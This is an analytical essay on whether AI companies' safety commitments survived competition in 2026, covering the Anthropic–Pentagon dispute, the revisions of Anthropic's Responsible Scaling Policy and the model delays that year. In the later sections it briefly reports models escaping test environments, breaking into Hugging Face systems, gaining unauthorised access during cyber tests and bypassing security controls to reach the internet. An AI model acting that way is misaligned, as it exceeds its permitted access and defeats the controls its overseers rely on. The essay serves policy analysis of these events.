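Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon agreement. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so the agreement's maximum value over two years was little more than one day's revenue. It is unclear how much of that money Anthropic lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

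The wider boycott was a much bigger threat. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the sanctions. The company told Lin that if the full ban took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

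Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the label had already cost it billions in lost business. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, and Anthropic had reason to stress its losses while asking courts for help.

Many consumers took Anthropic's side. Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, the day after the sanctions. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, found that Claude's US downloads rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day. ChatGPT's US downloads fell 13% on 28 February, and uninstalls rose 295% from the previous day.

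The boycott of ChatGPT was small compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT. A campaign called QuitGPT claimed in early March that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, but it counted people who signed up or shared its message as well as those who cancelled. OpenAI had just reported more than 900 million weekly users. Even if everyone in the campaign had left, ChatGPT would have lost about one user in 600.

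New subscribers could still have replaced the revenue from the Pentagon agreement. At $20 a month, about 420,000 people who stayed for a year would have paid Anthropic $100 million, the agreement's maximum value per year. But replacing $2 billion in lost business would have taken more than eight million subscribers.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February to more than $30 billion in early April. The dispute probably explains only a small part of that growth, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, many of which buy Claude for coding. The jump in downloads is better evidence that the dispute won customers, because it came within a day and ChatGPT's downloads fell.

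OpenAI won access to classified work and a chance to replace Claude. But in June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing models from Google and xAI as well as OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. The resignation and the brief are some evidence for Amodei's claim that a company's standards affect staff at its rivals, although few of those staff seem to have left.

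### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon said it had no plans for either of the banned uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but the public has no such control over the head of an AI company.

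A supplier's limits could also cause trouble in combat. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. A commander responding to a missile attack may not have time for that. If several suppliers each set their own limits, officers would also have to remember what each model was allowed to do. The Washington majority took seriously the risk of an overly restricted model stopping during an operation.

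Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. But it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control, and that as Claude's developer it was well placed to know this. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and an AI model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. A promise to obey the law might therefore allow much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

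The Pentagon's democratic argument is a good reason to let it choose a supplier whose terms it accepts. Anthropic offered to help it switch, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch. The argument is a much weaker reason for telling contractors to stop using Claude in non-military work. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, sees the dispute as a sign of a wider problem. If Congress wrote clear rules on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, much less would depend on a private contract.

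### A small customer with unusual powers

Anthropic's two bans survived the loss of the Pentagon agreement mainly because the company had many other customers. The new app users helped, but Anthropic could have afforded the loss without them. A company that depended on defence contracts for most of its income would have found it much harder to refuse.

Anthropic has not yet faced the full punishment, because Judge Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the broader boycott within a month. If a higher court reversed that decision and large contractors left, Anthropic's limits could cost it billions of dollars a year. Keeping them would then be much stronger evidence that a limit can survive pressure from a government. If Anthropic gave in, that would suggest the courts had protected the limits more than the market had.

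The September ruling may also affect companies that have never argued with the Pentagon. A supplier deciding whether to add a similar ban now has to consider the risk of getting a supply chain label as well as losing a contract. A rehearing that overturned the ruling would reduce the risk of a label.

The case would also support the race to the top much better than it does now if commercial data showed that many people who downloaded Claude in late February became paying subscribers, and if business buyers said the dispute had made them trust Anthropic more. If most of those who downloaded it stopped using it within weeks, the bans won the company publicity but few lasting customers.

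Anthropic can keep its bans for years, but they give the public limited protection because the Pentagon can use other companies' models for the same work. The limits on military AI therefore depend on the law, the Pentagon's own policies and any safeguards its other suppliers maintain.

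## Do written safety commitments survive when rivals do not match them?

Anthropic kept its two bans despite the Pentagon's ultimatum, but in the same week it gave up a much broader promise. On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei, the company published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. The Pentagon probably had nothing to do with this, because the policy covers catastrophic risks, not military contracts, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had set at least one of the accompanying goals by 19 February.

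### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first frontier safety framework from any company. It consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 includes security against theft of the model's weights and classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promised that if the safeguards weren't ready, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

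Even the first version of Anthropic's RSP had a very narrow exception for rivals. It applied only in an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Their example is a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, which Anthropic's own AI could help prevent.

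Under version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its requirements, it promised to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and to press the US government to regulate. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

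Anthropic also loosened the policy for reasons that had little to do with rivals. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and admitted finishing its latest round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 for the first time that month. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that a widely shared jailbreak was the greater danger. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a standard just before having to meet it.

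Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise to pause with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do, including keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second recommends measures for the whole industry, such as protecting the most dangerous models from theft by hostile states. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz points out that this goes much further than the 2024 exception, which required a rival to have reached a threshold first or be about to. The new policy allows Anthropic to reach one first without the safeguards it recommends.

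Anthropic has amended the policy four times since then. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

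Few companies have so openly cited rivals as a reason for loosening a commitment. Competition is therefore a more convincing explanation here than it was for Bing's chat limits or ChatGPT's adult mode, although blaming rivals also makes a company look better than admitting that a promise was too expensive.

In Gan's model, a lab that slowed down alone still made catastrophe less likely, so the argument doesn't establish that pausing alone is useless. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. Whether that is true depends heavily on how much good its safety research and its influence on other companies do, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of either.

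The other reason is that, as Williams and Freund explain, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Such a declaration could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause.

Such an incentive matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be more informative, but the company has more powerful models by the time the trials finish.

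A decision two weeks before the rewrite shows how the incentive could work. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on that risk anyway, so the incentive didn't lead to silence in this case. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

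Crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to a pause in every case, so the company has less reason to avoid admitting that it has crossed one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared it had met its new threshold for automated research. The declaration is consistent with this explanation, but it came in a filing to investors, and securities law gives companies other reasons to be candid.

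Anthropic also said that no single company could put in place some of the safeguards it might need. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". A company with no rivals could wait until it became possible, but a company with rivals would lose business by waiting, so the technical obstacle becomes a reason to drop the promise.

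### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix with three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation. For example, if AI systems normally gained the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power in a year, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold increase.

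| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it commits to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
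| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments leave a large gap where the collective action problem is worst, in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and one rival has excellent safeguards and the other has poor ones. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and not all its competitors are safe, so neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic would still have to try to match the careful rival's affordable safeguards, but could go ahead in the meantime.

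Under the policy, Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so. It used that freedom in April 2026, when it held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, although version 3.0 had no threshold for hacking. In November it also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company can therefore show restraint that its framework doesn't require, but rivals can't count on that restraint in advance.

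If Anthropic goes ahead largely because others already pose a similar danger, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. The Trust is a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. But in October 2026 Mowshowitz concluded from the company's securities filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

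### Other companies' competitor clauses

Other developers had begun to make some of their safeguards depend on rivals before Anthropic dropped its pause.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

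Google DeepMind takes a looser approach in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company argues that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant company adopts them, and it treats these as recommendations for the whole industry. Google's own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's version 3.0 moved closer to this position.

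Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 makes the comparison with rivals less openly. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it couldn't reduce the risk enough. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it.

| Framework | What rivals do | What the company may or must do |
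| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its requirements |
| Meta, February 2025 | Already make the same attack possible | May be able to continue development |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its requirements, but must stay stricter than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Don't adopt similar measures | May not adopt its own |
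| Anthropic, July 2026 | All adopt strong safeguards, or fall clearly behind | Must delay if its own safeguards aren't good enough |

OpenAI's clause offers the best protection against companies repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose safeguards could be scored, and OpenAI's scored 80 and a rival's 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 but no further. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't use it to respond, because OpenAI would still be stricter. But the minimum depends on the least careful developer of a dangerous model. If that developer had no safeguards, only OpenAI's own judgment about the overall risk would keep the company from dropping nearly all of its safeguards.

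Anthropic's current commitments differ from the others mainly in what they require when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Under its 2024 clause, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it learned that a rival was careless. Now it has to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are either careful or far behind. Williams and Freund similarly say that the company used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if others fell short, and now starts from weaker ones and raises them if others raise theirs.

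### Broken promise or honest correction

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quotes the commentator Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, a prediction market gave about a 0% chance that the commitments would ever force the company to pause. Mowshowitz thinks it was right to admit that the company wouldn't keep the promise, but he expects that people will trust its future promises less and that getting AI companies to cooperate will be harder.

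Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered such complaints in advance in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast". His defence fits the 2024 clause much better than the 2023 one, which covered only an extreme emergency. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky also argues that companies know too little about future AI to choose binding commitments well. That is a good argument for making fewer promises, but it doesn't help the people who had already relied on this one.

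Critics also worry that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own frameworks. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by early 2026, and Williams and Freund say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Those companies could weaken their commitments as Anthropic did without adopting the new reports it introduced at the same time. Evidence for this would be a company weakening a commitment and citing Anthropic's decision, or weakening one soon after that decision with no better explanation.

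Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could otherwise have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and then used the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They think dropping the promise openly was better. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, though they accept that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments and other companies.

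They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. This is an important point in its favour, but the safeguards it kept were relatively cheap. Anthropic says it could implement ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, and its newer classifiers are cheap to run. It gave up its promises to pause and to protect future models against theft by states, which could have cost it far more. Competition seems to have had a large effect on the safeguards Anthropic had only promised, but little on those already running.

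Anthropic has replaced the pause with a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of public, nonbinding safety goals. It completed one goal, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, in October 2026, almost three months early. That is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goal itself, and meeting it didn't require holding back a product.

### Matching a rival whose safeguards are hidden

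A promise to keep a limit only if rivals do the same can work better than an unconditional one. In the two-firm example, if Firm A promises to keep its limit no matter what, Firm B can earn 60 instead of 50 by lifting its own. But if A promises to keep its limit only as long as B does, B can expect that lifting its limit would lead A to do the same, leaving B with 45. B therefore keeps its limit, provided it believes A's promise and expects A to react quickly.

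This breaks down if A can't see what B is doing. Let *d* be the chance that A lifts its limit when B has lifted its own, and *f* the chance that A does so by mistake when B has kept its limit. B earns 15 less whenever A lifts its limit, so it can expect 60 − 15*d* if it lifts its own and 50 − 15*f* if it doesn't. Keeping the limit therefore pays only if

*d* − *f* ≥ 2/3

If A never wrongly suspects B, it has to catch at least two violations in three. If it wrongly suspects B one time in five, it has to catch about 87% of them. If A cannot observe B's conduct at all, it is equally likely to lift its limit whether B has kept its own limit or not. Then *d* equals *f*, and B gains 10 by lifting its limit, as it would if A had promised nothing.

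A must also keep its own commitment. Once B is holding back, A could earn 60 by lifting its limit, and Anthropic's board can change the policy whenever it likes. A may still keep its limit for fear that B would stop holding back in later years, but only if B would notice that A had lifted it.

Companies can test a rival's released chatbot much more easily than they can check how well the rival protects its weights or what its staff can do with an unreleased model. A promise to match rivals is therefore more likely to work for classifiers on public chatbots than for security or the pace of research, the main subjects of Anthropic's promises to delay.

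Competition also gives companies a reason to withhold evidence. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival considering whether to match Anthropic's caution would have to decide without that evidence.

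An evaluator can partly solve this problem by studying the confidential evidence and publishing only its conclusions. METR was free to disagree with Anthropic in public, and did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic would need a similar assessment of every competitor close to building a highly capable model, because its promise to match them lapses if even one of them can't show that it has strong safeguards.

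## What happened when AI companies held models back in 2026?

Six weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it held back the most capable model it had built. Over the rest of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed a release or slowed some training more than once. These delays are better evidence than a written policy of whether capability ceilings survive competition, because each company had something it could have sold or built sooner.

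### Nine weeks without a public Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. In the system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

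Anthropic gave the model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find flaws in their own products before attackers did. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the partners. Anthropic still made some money from the restricted release, charging partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what it later charged for the public version.

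Anthropic expected rivals to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, but OpenAI needed about one month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported on 5 May that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public with strict guardrails, had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of hacking exercises. Two days later, OpenAI began to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer guardrails, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

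OpenAI therefore restricted the more permissive version, as Anthropic had, but did not keep the underlying model from the public. OpenAI was probably not copying Anthropic. Machine Herald (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that Altman had dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing" days earlier, and that OpenAI built the new access rules on a vetting programme it already had.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. It kept Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for Glasswing partners, a group that had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

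Competition may have shortened the wait. By June, OpenAI had been selling a model with similar hacking ability for weeks, so withholding Mythos protected the public less and cost Anthropic more. But Anthropic had said from the start that wider access would depend on better safeguards, and Fable 5 had them. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The timing doesn't show whether Anthropic was hurrying or had simply finished its safety tests, since a company in either position might launch with classifiers that block too much and refine them later.

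The cost of the nine weeks is also hard to estimate. Anthropic lost public sales of its best model, but it could still sell its older ones, and OpenAI did not use the time to offer the public an equally capable model without guardrails. The US government may have done Anthropic more commercial harm than the delay did when its export controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models in June. That month OpenAI expanded its partnerships abroad and updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios could not establish why the government treated the two companies differently (*White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026).

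### OpenAI slows down Astra

In July several OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI responded in August with a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the level above "High". OpenAI slowed the release even though Anthropic, its closest rival, had said days earlier that its own most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards it had described.

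OpenAI published Astra's system card and introduced always-on agents powered by the model in September, so the release came no more than about eight weeks after the announcement. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much by waiting. Competition from Astra was one of the reasons Mowshowitz gave for Anthropic's disappointing growth in the third quarter.

Staff may have influenced OpenAI as much as customers did. Its head of safety systems and several others who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. This is one outsider's opinion, but it fits Amodei's claim that companies compete for employees who care about safety. Freedman also expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts last.

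OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. The framework may well have needed updating. But when a company revises its risk levels while a model is close to reaching one, outsiders find it harder to tell whether the model was released because its safeguards were better or because the rule was looser.

### Anthropic's pause comes to light

At the start of September Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some work, after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It had also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed when Anthropic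 announced the pause, but some high-risk exercises were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring.

Anthropic paused after its own incidents, so it probably wasn't trying to outdo OpenAI, though its pause lasted longer than OpenAI's two weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited *Pacing the Frontier*, the July open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development. The letter may have helped, but both companies had an obvious reason to stop training that might be teaching their models to break into other people's computers.

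When Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, it did not mention this one. The two positions are compatible, since the August argument was about its models' capabilities and the pause was about specific incidents. But a rival that wanted to match Anthropic's restraint could not have known its full extent.

The pause interrupted some of Anthropic's commercial work. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features for a time. But it continued to release models. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, dates the general availability of Fable 5.1 to 1 September, around the time the company disclosed the pause.

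Later in September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. Anthropic committed to taking only one of its three steps alone, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The other two steps called for governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together, and for the United States to coordinate with China. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman, in his reply, backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean an end to innovation.

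OpenAI delayed training again that month, this time for its most powerful models, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Both delays followed an incident, so they show that OpenAI will delay training to deal with a visible failure, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so to prevent one.

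### A threshold without a delay

On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It presumably meant the part of the threshold that requires the pace of progress to have doubled, since it still employs many researchers. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the gain came from AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

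The finding probably did not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Its policy requires a delay only if the company is clearly ahead or if all its close competitors can show that they are safe. Neither seems to have been true in November. Amodei wrote that month that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As for safety, OpenAI had to halt some training in September because a model had bypassed its controls.

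When Anthropic did announce a delay 20 days later, Amodei called it proactive and did not say the policy required it. The finding may still have influenced him. One of the measures he announced limits the use of new models in AI research, the risk the threshold covers.

### Three delays announced on one day

News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed on 30 November. Eadicicco described a pause in the general release of new models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applied the six weeks to a public release. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) correctly distinguished the training delay from the pause in releases. The six weeks apply to only one of the three delays described in Amodei's essay.

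| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | Amodei gave no length | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring |

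The delay in pretraining affected a model that did not yet exist. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that customers could still use all of Anthropic's current models. The pause in general releases is closer to a capability ceiling on products. Amodei wrote that the pause had already delayed some launches.

Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that competition limits how long Anthropic will wait on its own, although Amodei also called the 14 days an experiment that might be extended.

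According to Amodei, no safety or security incident caused the delay in pretraining. That sets it apart from the training pauses earlier in the year. But the company was under pressure from critics. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day it listed its shares. Days before the protest, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

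### What six weeks cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the companies are so close. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest US rival, it would give up almost half its lead. He estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, so Anthropic would usually give up at least about an eighth of its lead over them.

Those figures hold only if the delay moves everything back by six weeks, and it may not. Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would use the same computers for the later stages of training. The company would then lose less than six weeks, and perhaps very little. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

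The staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a routine gap between models. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and safeguards work, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of the teams that make its models more capable. A company that only wanted good publicity could have given up much less.

### OpenAI answers with an essay

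OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes the essay's two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits together.

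A shared limit would address the collective action problem directly, but the essay commits OpenAI to little unless others join. Downes, a Canadian researcher of online learning, called the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point about the word "evolving", since a limit that rises whenever a company approaches it restrains nobody. The second principle could mean more if someone other than the developer judged the safeguards.

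*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions OpenAI's September delay but no new one to match Anthropic's. Google was pressing ahead. Constantin reported that on 29 November, the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Anthropic's example had not visibly slowed either rival by early December, though a few days was too little time to expect much effect.

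### Why Anthropic's shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. In the South Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, 정 (2026) put the gain in the company's value at $190 billion and mentioned the view that stronger safety measures had increased trust in Anthropic. If the six-week delay did cause that gain, it would be strong evidence for the race to the top.

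Anthropic's shares probably didn't rise on 30 November because it had delayed a model. They had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The week before, they had fallen below their offer price of $83, which attracted bargain hunters. Other AI shares also rose on 30 November, including those of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which gained 7.4% although it had not delayed a model.

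金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) attributed the rise in Anthropic's share price to rumours of strong revenue in November. It cited an analyst who expected annualised revenue to have grown by about 10% that month, from $81 billion at the end of October.

The timing of the gain fits a mixture of causes. Nolan reported that the shares rose about 7% at the market open, after Amodei had published the essay. More than half of the day's gain therefore came later. Some investors may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic's next model would be unusually powerful.

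The share price suggests that investors weren't very worried about the six-week delay. They had little reason to worry, because the current models were selling well and the next one would not have earned anything for months. A delay that left Anthropic without a competitive product would test their patience much more.

### Did restraint survive competition?

The optimistic reading of 2026 is that companies can hold back even while competing. Anthropic withheld its best model from the public in April and delayed training in November, though no incident had forced it to. OpenAI slowed Astra after Anthropic had declined to pause. Neither company abandoned a delay in response to a rival's refusal to join, although the simplest version of the erosion argument predicts that they would.

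The sceptical reading is that companies hold models back only when they lose little by it. Every delay with a known end lasted about nine weeks or less, and both companies had other strong models to sell in the meantime. For comparison, six weeks is about 3% of the extra time that labs in Gan's model take under a common rule.

I find the sceptical reading more convincing so far, except for its claim that only the leader held back. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it reported better results than OpenAI's and Google's models on every benchmark it used, so OpenAI's public models were probably behind when OpenAI slowed Astra in August. But OpenAI was close behind, and Astra was nearly ready. Nothing in 2026 tested whether a company would keep waiting while a rival pulled far ahead and took its customers.

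### What to watch for in 2027

January will be an early test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If the company starts pretraining on schedule, outsiders will learn little unless it also publishes the standard it set and the evidence that it met that standard. An extension would be more informative, especially if OpenAI or Google had just released a better model.

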